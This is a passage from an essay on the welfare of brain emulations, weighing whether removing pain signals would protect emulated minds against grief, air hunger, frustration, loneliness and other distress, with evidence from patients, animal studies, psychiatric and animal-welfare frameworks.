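Roger rated the intensity of the pain on two of the cold trials and its unpleasantness on the other two. The researchers explained the difference to him by comparing pain to a radio, which can be loud without being annoying. They repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because of his memory loss. He gave the maximum rating of 10 on three trials and 8.7 on the fourth. He kept his hand in the cold water for an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men.

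His behaviour matched his ratings. In the cold water, he shouted, his heart sped up, and he grimaced about as much as other men do in the same test. An expert who scored his face from silent video, without knowing which water he was in, saw signs of pain only in the cold trials. In the warm water, he said he was comfortable and made jokes.

Roger also seemed to understand what the researchers meant by unpleasantness. He has diabetes and has to prick his finger for blood tests, which he said is painful but bothers him less because he has to do it. When they asked how emotional pain differs from physical pain, he said that with emotional pain you can't find a spot to put a bandage on.

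This is strong evidence that a person can find pain very unpleasant without most of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala. That is a serious problem for affect removal, because these are the obvious regions to disable. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that these regions may control the unpleasantness of pain more than they produce it. Roger's strong reactions are consistent with this, but the comparison is imperfect because the healthy men were 26 years younger on average.

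Roger's case has other limits. He had lived with the damage for 27 years, and the researchers think surviving parts of his brain had probably taken over from the damaged ones. If they had tested him a week after the infection, he might have been indifferent to the cold water. His thalamus and brainstem were mostly intact, as was some cortex just above the anterior cingulate on the left. The researchers tried to scan his brain during pain to see which regions were active, but he couldn't keep still.

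An emulation whose connections can change might recover in the same way, and the unpleasantness might return in cells the programmer isn't monitoring.

### Silencing pain cells in the amygdala

Viruses and strokes destroy brain cells indiscriminately, but researchers can silence selected cells in mice. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) fitted mice with miniature microscopes to watch individual neurons in the basolateral amygdala, where the amygdala receives much of its sensory information. When they pricked one of each mouse's hind paws or put painfully hot or cold liquid on it, about 24 percent of the active neurons responded.

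In other mice, the researchers used a genetic method to put an engineered receptor into neurons that were active during pinpricks, then silenced those neurons with a drug that acts on the receptor. The mice still pulled their paws away from a pinprick, but paid less attention to the paw afterwards and made less effort to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, they visited the ends more often and stayed there longer than untreated mice did.

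The method also worked for chronic pain. After a nerve injury, even a light touch can hurt, and the researchers used light touch to find which neurons to silence in injured mice. Silencing those neurons made the mice almost indifferent to whether a floor was neutral or cold, though their reflexes remained oversensitive.

Corder and colleagues tested whether the intervention had changed anything else. Anxious mice avoid the exposed arms of a raised maze, and the treated mice avoided them as much as before. They also still liked sugar water. So the intervention seems to have spared at least one kind of anxiety and one kind of pleasure.

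The researchers recorded the neurons' responses to a bad smell, a bitter taste, a loud noise and a puff of air in the face, but the silencing experiments did not cover these. The recordings give some reason to expect side effects from silencing. About 24 of every 100 active neurons responded to the painful stimuli, and only about six of those responded to nothing else. Silencing only those six would leave the other 18 still responding to pain. Silencing all 24 might also dull the emulation's reactions to noise and bitter tastes, and perhaps some of its pleasure, since about seven of them also responded to sugar water.

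Roger has no amygdala, yet cold water distressed him more than it distresses most people. His result may differ from the mice's because mice depend more on the amygdala than people do, or because the drug silenced the mouse neurons only briefly, while Roger's brain had decades to adapt. The mouse experiment therefore doesn't show that silencing these cells permanently would make pain less distressing.

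### Imitating morphine in the cingulate

Morphine makes pain less unpleasant partly by acting on cells in the anterior cingulate that have mu-opioid receptors. In January 2026, Corinna Oswell, Gregory Corder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had imitated this effect in mice without giving them morphine. Their gene therapy makes these cells produce a receptor that lets a drug quieten them. They measured pain with an artificial intelligence program that tracks a mouse's natural behaviour.

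Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) reports that the treatment gave lasting relief without affecting normal sensation or triggering the reward pathways that can lead to addiction. This is encouraging for affect removal, since the cells are a much smaller target than the whole cingulate. But the results don't show whether the treatment affects other kinds of distress, such as whether a treated mouse would be less upset by isolation, nausea or a shortage of air. The treatment has not reached human trials.

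Experiments on the same kind of cell in rats also point to a fairly specific role. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions*, a 2026 review, describes experiments that destroyed these cells in the front of the cingulate. Rats in pain normally come to prefer a place where they have had pain relief, but these rats did not. They still came to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so they could still learn from a reward. Perhaps the pain no longer bothered them, so there was nothing to relieve. Or it may have bothered them as much as ever, and they got no satisfaction when it stopped. In that case, disabling the same cells in an emulation might not reduce its suffering.

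### Narrow and broad targets

Recent animal experiments suggest that distress has many partly separate circuits, even within a single brain region. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions* describes two groups of cells in the thalamus of mice with facial nerve pain, one carrying the pain and the other the anxiety that comes with it. Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct CaMKII neurons in anterior cingulate cortex regulate anxiety-like behavior*, link distinct cingulate neurons to anxiety and loss of appetite during inflammatory pain. Depression caused by chronic pain seems to need another circuit. *A pathway from the anterior cingulate cortex to the lateral habenula* (2026) reports that in male mice this depression depends on overactivity in a path from the cingulate to the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain.

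A programmer who silenced just one of these groups would probably leave the others working. The emulation might stop minding pain but remain anxious, or stop being anxious but still feel sick.

Some targets have broader effects. *The medial orbitofrontal cortex mediates neuropathic pain and anxiodepressive-like behaviors* reports that silencing cells in part of the frontal lobe made mice with nerve injuries less sensitive to pain and reduced their signs of anxiety and depression. This seems to protect better against suffering, but the mice were in chronic pain, so some of their anxiety may have eased because their pain did. The researchers were also looking for signs of distress, and a mouse that has lost interest in its surroundings can look like a calm one.

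Motivation is at risk because it depends on some of the same regions. *Chemogenetics identifies separate area 25 brain circuits involved in anhedonia and anxiety* describes experiments in which researchers increased activity in the subgenual cingulate of marmosets. When they activated its path to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, the monkeys showed less excitement at a signal that a reward was coming. A separate path affected anxiety. Disabling the whole region would therefore change both enthusiasm and anxiety, but a programmer who could control each path separately might reduce anxiety without affecting enthusiasm.

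In the 1940s, surgeons treated severe pain with lobotomy, cutting many of the connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. Some patients said they still had the pain but no longer worried about it. Many also became passive, tactless or childish, and their families often felt they had lost the person they knew. Surgeons developed cingulotomy partly to keep the relief while doing less damage.

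A programmer could instead combine several narrow changes, such as one for pain, one for air hunger and one for fear. This would be slower, but the programmer could test each change separately and reverse it if the emulation lost interest in things it used to enjoy. The combination could still do more harm than any single change, because many cells take part in more than one state. No one has listed all the circuits that would need changing either, and Roger's case suggests that the brain may compensate for some of the changes.

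Large injuries to both the anterior cingulate and the neighbouring supplementary motor area, which helps start movements, can cause akinetic mutism. People with this condition are awake but hardly move or speak, and are often completely indifferent to pain. In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who had recovered from akinetic mutism caused by a stroke. She didn't remember being distressed. She said she hadn't spoken because she had nothing to say, and that nothing had mattered to her. An emulation in this state might not suffer, but it also wouldn't ask to be changed back.

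## The cases compared, with a checklist for emulations

No known change to the brain stops every kind of suffering at once, short of an injury as drastic as the one that causes akinetic mutism. The table compares eleven kinds of suffering, using the same four questions as before. "Humans" or "animals" after an answer means someone has shown it directly in humans or animals, though sometimes in only one patient. "Inferred" means the answer follows from other evidence but nobody has properly tested it.

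| Form of distress | What drives it? | Does it survive input removal? | Does it survive affect removal or opioids? | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain from injury | Nociceptors (humans) | No, though some pain begins in the brain (humans) | Often weaker, but severe in Roger (humans) | Usually its signals (humans) |
| Grief and rejection | Sight, hearing and memory (humans) | Yes (humans) | Opioids calm separated infants (animals); affect removal unknown | No (inferred) |
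| Mental pain | Thoughts and mood (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Buprenorphine may ease it (humans) | No (inferred) |
| Fear of outside threats | The senses, warnings and memory (humans) | Yes (inferred) | Mostly lost without the amygdala (humans) | No, if memory is enough (inferred) |
| Panic | Carbon dioxide or a racing heart (humans) | Yes (inferred) | Yes, without the amygdala (humans) | Usually its signals (inferred) |
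| Air hunger | Carbon dioxide and the command to breathe (humans) | Yes, after high spinal injury (humans) | Morphine eases it in the laboratory (humans) | Its signals, but not working muscles (humans) |
| Thirst and hunger | Salt and hormones in the blood (animals) | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | Its signals (inferred) |
| Itch | Itch fibres, a kind of nociceptor (humans) | Not if itch fibres are silent; worse if they are spared (animals) | Morphine often causes it (humans); affect removal unknown | Usually signals from skin (humans) |
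| Nausea from poisons | The blood and the vagus nerve (animals) | Mostly (inferred) | Morphine often causes it (humans); affect removal unknown | Its signals (inferred) |
| Motion sickness | Movement that differs from what the brain expects (humans) | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | Balance signals (humans) |
| Delirium | Illness, surgery or drugs (humans) | Yes (inferred) | Opioids can cause it (humans); affect removal unknown | Unknown |

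Only pain and itch clearly begin in nociceptors, although some of the gut fibres that cause nausea may count as nociceptors too. Silencing nociceptors should therefore leave the other states largely intact. However, seven of the eleven answers about removing input are inferences. They are fairly safe because most of these states' triggers are well known, but a survey of anxiety, panic and nausea in people born unable to feel pain would be better evidence.

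Several states share a later stage of processing with pain. In mice, the parabrachial alarm neurons respond to injury, itch, poisons, spinning and some frightening sights and sounds. This is the best evidence of a common path, but mice still freeze at a shadow when these neurons are silent. Many of these states also activate the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, which is weaker evidence.

Itch is the only state in the table known to get worse when nociceptors stop passing on their signals. Opioids can cause itch, nausea and delirium while they relieve pain.

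An emulation's builders have the most control over air hunger, thirst, hunger and motion sickness, which depend on signals that a program has to supply. They have the least control over grief and mental pain.

### Five negative constructs from psychiatry

These eleven states come from medicine and neuroscience, but an emulation might also suffer in ways that rarely send anyone to a doctor. One place to look for missing items is the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Cuthbert (2022), in *Research Domain Criteria (RDoC)*, explains that NIMH wanted new ways to study mental illness because evidence was growing that each psychiatric diagnosis covers a mixture of conditions. The framework is a grid in which each row is a construct (one function of the mind) and each column is a kind of evidence about it, such as circuits, behaviour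 or self-report.

One group of rows, the negative valence systems, covers responses to unpleasant situations. NIMH's *Definitions of the RDoC Domains and Constructs* lists five:

- Acute threat, or fear, is the activation of the brain's defensive system in response to a perceived danger, which may come from outside or inside the body.
- Potential threat, or anxiety, is the response to harm that might happen but is distant, ambiguous or uncertain. It makes an animal vigilant.
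- Sustained threat is an unpleasant state that follows weeks or months of exposure to something an animal would do well to escape. Its effects persist when the threat is absent.
- Loss is a state of deprivation of an important companion, object or situation. Shelter, status and control over one's own behaviour all count.
- Frustrative nonreward is the reaction to being unable to get a reward after repeated or sustained effort.

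The emulated widow could experience all five. Breaking glass downstairs is an acute threat. A rumour that the project may lose its funding is a potential threat, and months of such rumours are a sustained one. Her husband's death is a loss, and so is her lack of control over when the program runs. If she turns the tap every morning and no water comes, she experiences frustrative nonreward as well as thirst.

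NIMH's *Negative Valence Systems* (2011) describes the workshop that chose these constructs, whose participants included Michael Fanselow, Elizabeth Phelps and Helen Mayberg. They started with three draft constructs: fear, aggression and distress. They found "distress" too vague and split it into more specific constructs. They decided that aggression is a behaviour with several possible motives, and kept only the kind that follows a withheld reward. They included sustained threat provisionally because they were unsure whether it differs from prolonged acute threat. They left out guilt, shame and disgust, which did not fit their criteria well enough, but expected later researchers to add to the list.

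### Frustrative nonreward

Researchers would probably emulate animals to test them, and many animal tests involve withholding food or making it harder to get. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) defines frustration as the negative emotion that follows when a reward is unexpectedly missing, smaller, late or out of reach. By this definition, an empty dish frustrates a rat that has learned to expect food in it, but not one that has never seen food there.

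The classic experiments began in the laboratory of the psychologist Edward Tolman, who wanted to know whether animals learn to expect particular rewards. In a 1928 experiment there, monkeys that expected a banana found lettuce instead. They normally accepted lettuce, but this time they rejected it, and some became aggressive towards the experimenter. In another experiment that year, rats rejected sunflower seeds after the researchers had got them used to wet cereal.

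An animal might reject the second food because it likes the first one better. Later experiments therefore included a comparison group that had only received the lesser reward. Daniel (2025), in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, describes the usual design. Rats learn to run down a runway for a large reward, such as five food pellets, and then find only one. Afterwards they run more slowly than rats that have always received one pellet. If they had merely adjusted to the smaller reward, both groups would run at the same speed. In Leo Crespi's 1942 experiment of this kind, the difference took time to emerge and peaked four to six trials after the switch.

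In a version with sugar water, rats drink a 32 percent solution for five minutes a day for ten days, and then researchers switch them to 4 percent. For several days, these rats drink less of the weak solution than rats that have never had anything stronger. Green and colleagues report that the switch also causes a stress response, and that injecting the anti-anxiety drug diazepam into the amygdala eliminates the drop. In another experiment, rats drank more alcohol after sessions with the weaker solution, perhaps for relief. These findings suggest that the rats were upset and had not just learned that the sugar was weaker.

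Frustration can also make animals try harder. In the double-runway experiment, rats ran down two runways in turn, and they ran faster in the second when food was unexpectedly missing from the first. Critics pointed out that eating might have slowed the rats that found food. A later experiment with a similar design varied the wait between the two stages. After 2 seconds, animals responded faster if they had missed a reward, but after 20 seconds the difference had disappeared. With the longer wait, responses were slower after a missed reward and faster after a reward, so both explanations were partly right.

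Pain and frustration affect each other. Rats react more strongly to a reduced reward after a painful injection, and a reduced reward makes them less sensitive to pain. Opioids ease the effects of frustration, but so do alcohol and anti-anxiety drugs, so the opioid effect is no better evidence that frustration is a kind of pain than it was that grief is. Weak sugar water doesn't activate nociceptors, so it could still frustrate an emulated rat whose nociceptors are silent.

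People get more frustrated when their way to a reward is blocked than when the reward is withheld, especially if they have nearly reached it. Green and colleagues also treat exclusion from the ball game Cyberball as a withheld social reward, and state that it consistently activates the dorsal anterior cingulate. That part of their argument is weak, because the meta-analysis of 53 Cyberball studies found no reliable activity there.

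The evidence from mice is mixed. Daniel gave 64 mice sugar solutions of various strengths, then switched some of them to a weaker one. The switched mice never drank significantly less than mice that had always had the weaker solution, and on two days they drank more. But even before the switch, the mice had drunk similar amounts of the strong and weak solutions, so the loss may not have mattered much to them. *A New Behavioral Paradigm for Frustrative Nonreward in Juvenile Mice* (Naik, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method. According to Daniel's summary, thirsty mice learned to shuttle between the two ends of a runway for water. After three days, the researchers began to reward only half of their visits, and on the fifth day only a fifth. The mice ran faster and visited more often than mice that always got water, and they were more aggressive in tests immediately afterwards.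 So mice can probably be frustrated, though switching them to a weaker sugar solution may be a poor way to do it.

Restarting an emulation could repeat this frustration indefinitely. A simple learning rule shows why:

new expectation = old expectation + 0.5 × (reward received − old expectation)

Suppose an emulated rat expects 32 percent sugar and gets 4 percent, and each session moves its expectation halfway toward what it got. The rate of 0.5 is invented for this example. The first shortfall is 28 percentage points, and the rat's expectation drops to 18 percent. In the next four sessions, the shortfalls are 14, 7, 3.5 and 1.75, so the total over five sessions is about 54. If researchers restart the rat from the same recording before every session, it will expect 32 percent each time, and the shortfalls will add up to 140. The rat will not remember the earlier disappointments, but each one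 may feel as bad as the first.

### What RDoC leaves out

A programmer who used the five constructs as a checklist would check for frustration and loss of control, which have no rows in the table of medical cases. But in January 2026, none of the six domains in NIMH's *RDoC Matrix* had a construct for pain, air hunger, thirst, itch or nausea, though the definition of arousal mentions hunger and thirst as drives that can regulate it. The programmer could therefore check every negative construct and still miss air hunger in the emulation.

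Two of the missing states, air hunger and pain, appear as ways to cause fear. NIMH's *Acute Threat (“Fear”)* lists carbon dioxide inhalation among its tests, along with the cold pressor test, in which a person holds a hand in icy water. Anyone who used this page as a welfare checklist would record the fear and overlook the other two states. The page also lists reduced sensitivity to pain as a behaviour that accompanies fear, so an emulated mouse that ignored an injury might be frightened rather than comfortable.

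Loneliness is easy to miss for a different reason. NIMH's *RDoC Snapshot* (2018) lists distress upon separation under attachment, in the domain of social processes. The category of loss covers a mouse that once had companions, but not a mouse emulated from an animal that had always lived alone.

NIMH designed RDoC to guide research on mental disorders, and these gaps are no criticism of it in that role. *A data driven latent variable approach to validating the research* (2025) addressed the separate question of whether RDoC divides the mind correctly, by testing it against brain scans from many different tasks. A revised model, with one factor common to all the tasks and a divided cognitive domain, fitted the scans better. The analysis also found that RDoC under-represents arousal and regulatory systems.

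### The Five Domains model

Animal welfare science has a list whose purpose is closer to that of a checklist for emulations. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that began in 1994 as a way to judge how much research, teaching and testing harm animals. New Zealand has required its use in the ethical review of such work since 1997. An assessor gathers evidence in four domains (nutrition, physical environment, health and behavioural interactions) and uses it to infer the fifth, the animal's mental state.

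The first version named only thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear and pain, and used "distress" for everything else. Welfare scientists later found that word too general, as did the NIMH workshop. Mellor and colleagues now distinguish two groups of negative feelings. Survival-critical feelings reflect a disturbance inside the body and include breathlessness, thirst, hunger, pain, nausea, dizziness, weakness and sickness. Situation-related feelings reflect how an animal perceives its surroundings and include frustration, anger, helplessness, loneliness, boredom, depression, anxiety, fear and panic.

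These groups fill most of the gaps in RDoC. Neither RDoC nor the model includes itch, though the model allows assessors to add feelings that suit a species. The model also assumes that an animal can usually correct the disturbance behind a survival-critical feeling through its behaviour, but drinking would not help an emulated mouse if the virtual water did not change its simulated blood. Mellor and colleagues warn that unpleasant experiences an animal cannot relieve may harm it more than intense but brief ones.

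The model has two rules that would be useful for emulations. First, an assessor cannot treat a risk as proof of suffering, so housing an animal alone is a reason to look for signs of loneliness but does not prove that the animal is lonely. Second, assessors grade each harm from A (none) to E (very severe) but do not combine the grades into one score, because nobody knows how to weigh one kind of feeling against another.

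*Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* points out that the model rests on hedonism, the view that only an animal's feelings matter to its welfare. Someone who thinks freedom or natural behaviour matters in itself would want a longer list. This limit doesn't matter for a checklist of suffering, because suffering is by definition felt.

### Auditing an emulated mouse

The table below combines the two frameworks with the medical cases. It applies to a mouse emulated with a spinal cord and a simulated body, living alone in a plain virtual box with food and water. The programmers have set all its nociceptors, including the itch fibres, to zero.

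| Item | What to inspect | What a reading could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Cells in the spinal cord and amygdala that respond to injury in living mice | Whether it hurts, since some of these cells also respond to touch, noise or taste |
| Air hunger | Carbon dioxide, oxygen, lung stretch and the brainstem's command to breathe | Whether a mismatch between command and breath is felt |
| Thirst | Saltiness of the blood and activity in the median preoptic nucleus | Whether a long-lasting deficit still feels as bad as at first |
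| Hunger | Leptin and activity in AgRP neurons | Whether the mouse is miserable or looking forward to food |
| Itch | Activity in GRPR neurons, and scratching | Whether scratching is only a reflex |
| Nausea | Neurons in the area postrema | Whether the mouse feels sick or has eaten a fatty meal |
| Motion sickness and disorientation | The gap between the balance signal and the mouse's movements | Whether its brain has learned to expect the gap |
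| Sickness and weakness | Simulated immune signals and energy stores | Whether a motionless mouse feels ill or is resting |
| Acute threat | CGRP neurons in the parabrachial nucleus and thalamus, and freezing | Whether fear accompanies the defensive response |
| Potential threat | The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region near the amygdala, and avoidance of open space | Whether caution feels unpleasant |
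| Sustained threat | Stress hormones over several weeks | Whether the events that raised them were bad or good |
| Loss and loneliness | Time spent alone, and efforts to reach another mouse | Whether a mouse that makes no effort is content or has given up |
| Frustrative nonreward | The gap between expected and received reward, and activity in the habenula | How unpleasant the gap is |
| Boredom | Variety in what the mouse senses, and how much it explores | Whether inactivity is restful or tedious |

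Suppose the laboratory runs the audit after 30 days. Carbon dioxide, lung stretch and the balance signal are all normal. But the mouse's AgRP neurons have been highly active since the first day, and it eats constantly from a full hopper. The programmers discover that they never supplied leptin. The audit is best at finding this sort of fault, because the correct value is known from living mice and the correction is simple. The programmers can add the hormone without first settling how hunger feels to a mouse.

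In the next reading, some of the amygdala cells that respond to injury fire several times an hour, although no nociceptor is active. The mouse may have developed pain that begins in its brain, or the cells may be responding to the noise of the food hopper. The programmers could silence the hopper for a day. If the cells stopped firing, pain would be a less likely explanation, but the noise might still have been unpleasant.

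The mouse's stress hormones are also high. The NIMH workshop considered these hormones one of the most popular measures of negative states, but noted that exciting or pleasant events raise them too. In this mouse, hunger, the bare box or the lack of company could explain the high reading. A second reading after the programmers supply leptin would help separate these causes.

To check for loneliness, the laboratory could add a second mouse behind a door and measure how hard the first one works to open it. Choices like this are better evidence than activity in a single group of cells because they show what the mouse will work to get. They still don't prove that the mouse feels anything, and the test could also harm it. If the door stops opening once the researchers have their data, the mouse loses both a companion and a reward it had come to expect.

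A low reading is as easy to misinterpret as a high one, because hunger or fear can mask pain, and a mouse that has stopped trying to escape may look calm. The laboratory should therefore interpret the checklist items together.

If the emulation were built only from a wiring diagram, the programmers could not identify many of the cells listed in the table, but they could still inspect the body variables and watch what the mouse does.

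The list is also limited by what people can imagine. Mellor and colleagues point out that animals with senses humans lack may have feelings nobody has identified. Mice call to each other in ultrasound, recognise each other by smell and explore with their whiskers. A plain box that barely stimulates these senses might be unpleasant for a mouse in a way that has no human name, and a programmer would not know which cells to inspect.

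## Whether removing pain is too narrow a protection

Sandberg's suggestion to leave out pain signals is appealing partly because it could be done quickly. A programmer could silence an emulated mouse's nociceptors in an afternoon, while auditing the mouse for fourteen kinds of distress might take a laboratory weeks. The obvious criticism is that most other kinds of suffering would remain. Philosophers are still working on pain in emulations. In spring 2026, the University of Bonn's *If the code hurts* announced an article by Giuseppe Comerci on pain and virtual brains in the journal *AI and Ethics*.

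### The argument in five premises

A critic could argue as follows:

1. An emulation that can feel pain can also feel other states that are bad for it.
2. Most of these states would remain after a programmer removed pain.
3. Some of them can be as bad as severe pain.
4. Emulations would probably experience them often.
5. A protection is too narrow if it leaves severe and likely suffering that developers could prevent at a reasonable cost.

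If all five are true, removing pain is too narrow a protection.

Premise 1 follows from Sandberg's principle of analogy, at least for a faithful emulation of a whole brain. It might be false for a model of only part of a brain.

Premise 2 is well supported for input removal, because only pain and itch clearly begin in nociceptors. It is less certain for affect removal, which might dull some other states too.

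Premise 3 is hard to deny. Chronic itch can be about as burdensome as chronic pain, and air hunger can be more threatening than equally intense pain. These comparisons don't show that anything is as bad as the worst pain, but the premise doesn't require that.

Premise 4 depends on how people would use emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of people's brains. Her thinking is incoherent at first, and after the equivalent of several million years of processing, it resembles dreaming or psychosis. The company's engineers later cause her stress, anxiety or fear whenever her thoughts conflict with the goals they want her to have. They also put her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to check that she keeps those goals. Removing pain would prevent almost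 none of these experiences.

Bradley and Saad present Emma as an illustration, not a prediction, so her story is weak evidence about what would usually happen. A better reason to accept the premise is that early emulations would probably have many faults, and a fault in a simulated body can cause hunger, nausea or air hunger. Another is that researchers would want to use emulated animals for experiments they now do on living ones, many of which involve fear, isolation or withheld food.

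Premise 5 needs a qualification. The argument is a good objection to relying on pain removal alone, but not to using it as one protection among several. A seat belt doesn't protect anyone from a fire, but that doesn't make it too narrow, because cars have other protections.

### If consciousness began with pain

One theory gives pain a more basic role than other unpleasant states. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (Baron, Minert and Devor, 2025) proposes that raw consciousness emerged with pain. Seeing a face requires a lot of processing in the cortex, but pain's signal to fight or flee is available at the first synapse in the central nervous system. In this view, circuits beneath the cortex produced conscious pain long before the cortex began to send them the results of its more complex processing.

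Devor argued in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* (2007) that electrically stimulating the cortical areas that respond to pain doesn't cause pain, and that damage to the cortex doesn't eliminate it. Baron and Devor (2022), in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, developed the idea that the experience of pain arises in the brainstem. Roger's strong reaction to cold water fits this idea, since his brain damage mostly spared the brainstem.

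The evidence from stimulation is less clear than Devor suggested. In 2012, Laure Mazzola and colleagues reported on 4,160 electrical stimulations of the cortex in people with epilepsy. Only about 1.4 percent caused pain, all of them in or near the rear of the insula. Baron and Devor could reply that the stimulation spread to circuits beneath the cortex.

If the theory is right, disabling parts of the cortex would be a poor way to relieve an emulation's pain. Premise 1 might also be false of an emulated brainstem, which could perhaps feel pain but not grief. Removing pain from such a model might prevent most of the suffering it was capable of.

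Even under the theory, removing pain wouldn't be enough to prevent suffering in a whole emulated brain. Silencing the nociceptors would leave the old circuits in place, and the cortex could still activate them with the thought of a dead husband. Disabling those circuits might end all conscious experience, including pleasure. That would prevent suffering, but hardly anyone would want their brain emulated that way.

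### The case for removing pain anyway

Pain includes some of the worst states a person can be in, and removing its inputs is an easy way to prevent much of it. Preventing some suffering is also better than preventing none. A vet gives a dog an anaesthetic before surgery even though the drug won't relieve its loneliness in the kennels.

Bradley and Saad accept that disabling Emma's "pain center" might make her less susceptible to suffering, but they think it would probably harm her by impairing her ability to function. They compare this to the difficulty of changing how a language model behaves in one narrow area without affecting its behaviour elsewhere.

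This objection is stronger against affect removal than against input removal. Cingulotomy can reduce initiative, whereas the main danger of lacking nociceptors is unnoticed injury. A programmer can prevent that by making a virtual body that nothing injures. But an emulation that operates a robot or looks after any other real machine would need some other warning of damage.

Input removal is therefore worth doing if the programmer also silences the itch fibres, keeps the brain's own opioids, and checks later for pain that begins in the brain.

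### False assurance and harsher use

Removing pain could still increase total suffering if it made people less careful. Let p be the share of an emulation's suffering that comes from pain, and let k be the factor by which all the other suffering grows because people believe the emulation is safe. They might run more copies, run them for longer or choose harsher experiments. Then

suffering after removal = (1 − p) × k × suffering before

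and removal makes things worse if k is greater than 1 / (1 − p).

| Share of suffering that comes from pain | Growth in other suffering that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 400% |

Nobody knows either number for emulations. But the calculation suggests that the worry is most serious where pain was only a small part of the problem, as in an experiment on social isolation, and much less serious for an experiment on burns.

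Other kinds of suffering may grow. Bradley and Saad point out that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. An emulation that never screams may look well treated, even if it is lonely or short of air.

Some researchers already use painlessness to argue for weaker rights. *The conductor model of consciousness* (Benitez et al., 2024) proposes a "human-AI deal" for conscious machines. Engineers would spare the machines the unpleasantness of pain, and in return humans would keep legal priority. The machines would still have some rights and could try to renegotiate. But if relief from pain were all they received, a machine that could grieve or panic would have given up equal rights for protection from only one kind of suffering.

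Existing animal law covers more than pain. Britain regulates experiments that may cause a living animal "pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm". If a future law applied the same wording to emulations, a laboratory couldn't escape regulation by removing only pain.

The risk that pain removal will falsely reassure people is a reason to control how laboratories describe and use it. It is a much weaker reason to leave pain in, because it would be perverse to let emulations feel pain so that people remember to treat them well.

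### Livestock that do not mind pain

A similar dispute began in 2009, when the philosopher Adam Shriver proposed breeding farm animals that don't mind pain. He thought factory farming caused enormous suffering, but decades of moral argument had not reduced the demand for meat. If people would not give up factory farming, he argued, they should at least farm animals that suffer less.

Shriver based the proposal on experiments with mice that Zhou-Feng Chen's group had bred to lack a peptide linked to the anterior cingulate cortex. The mice reacted normally to heat and pressure but did not learn to avoid places where they had felt pain. Shriver wanted to remove pain's affect rather than its sensory input because livestock that felt no injury at all would hurt themselves.

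The objections to making farm animals indifferent to pain resemble those to removing pain from emulations. A sow that didn't mind pain could still be frightened or bored in a crate too narrow to turn round in, and a cow might still call for her calf. Farmers might also keep such animals in worse conditions, since the animals would be less troubled by injuries.

Some people would object even if the animals suffered less overall. In 2008, the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed hens that are blind from birth, which seem less troubled by crowding than hens that can see. Many people feel it would be wrong to breed hens to be blind for this reason, although it is hard to say who would be worse off. They may think people should change the farm to suit the hen.

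This last objection is also relevant to emulations, but a programmer can change the "farm" much more easily than a farmer can. A larger pen costs a farmer money every year, whereas a larger virtual box may cost almost nothing. Bradley and Saad note that many people prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had a good life, and they expect the same market pressure to affect emulations. That pressure would be weakest against cheap measures, such as removing inputs or supplying virtual water, and much stronger against expensive ones, such as giving every emulation a companion.

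### Access Monitor Prevent

In 2022, Saad and Bradley had proposed a strategy against digital suffering in general, which they called Access Monitor Prevent. It has three steps:

1. Access: create an advanced digital system only if people can work out what it would feel.
2. Monitor: observe which states it enters when it runs.
3. Prevent: keep it out of states that have the markers of suffering.

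The access step relies on a test of "functional connectedness". A system passes if a normally functioning human brain could, in principle, gradually turn into it while working the same way throughout.

The philosopher David Chalmers devised the argument behind this test. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's neurons, a tenth at a time, with chips that do exactly what the neurons did. If an apple looked red to her at the start and green at the end, at least one of the ten steps must have caused at least a tenth of the change. The surgeons could then switch back and forth between the neurons and the chips at that step, and the colour she saw would keep changing. But because the chips do what the neurons did, she would go on saying that nothing had happened. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a change. They conclude that the finished machine,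 if it is conscious, has experiences much like hers.

The argument doesn't rule out small differences, which she might well miss. Anyone who believes that consciousness requires living tissue could also insist that her experience faded without her noticing.

In its strict form, the strategy conflicts with some ways of removing pain. Saad and Bradley point out that deleting a "pain center" would leave a system that no longer has the required connection to a normally functioning human, so nobody could be confident about what it felt. Silencing the nociceptors seems compatible with the strategy, because the brain would be in the same position as the brain of a person who isn't being hurt. The strict form would also forbid emulated mice, because a mouse brain doesn't work like a human one. Saad and Bradley leave extending the strategy to other animals for future research, although laboratory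 animals were Sandberg's main concern.

The markers should in principle detect much more than pain, because Saad and Bradley include what the system says, how it behaves, and any signs of suffering that neuroscience discovers. If the emulated widow said that she missed her husband, or cried at the sight of his cup, the monitor would detect her grief. The prevention step would then require the programmers to remove the cup, change how she responds to it or stop the run, even though she might prefer to grieve.

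The markers would miss some distress. Patients with quiet delirium can be as distressed as agitated ones, and nobody has a reliable brain signature for loneliness or dread. Saad and Bradley mention a stricter rule that allows only states with clear signs of not suffering. The rule would protect better against unknown kinds of distress, but might stop a run whenever the emulation did something unusual.

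Emma would be especially hard to monitor because much of her training puts her brain in states that no human brain has been in. Bradley and Saad admit that nobody could be confident she wasn't suffering in those states.

### Removing every unpleasant state

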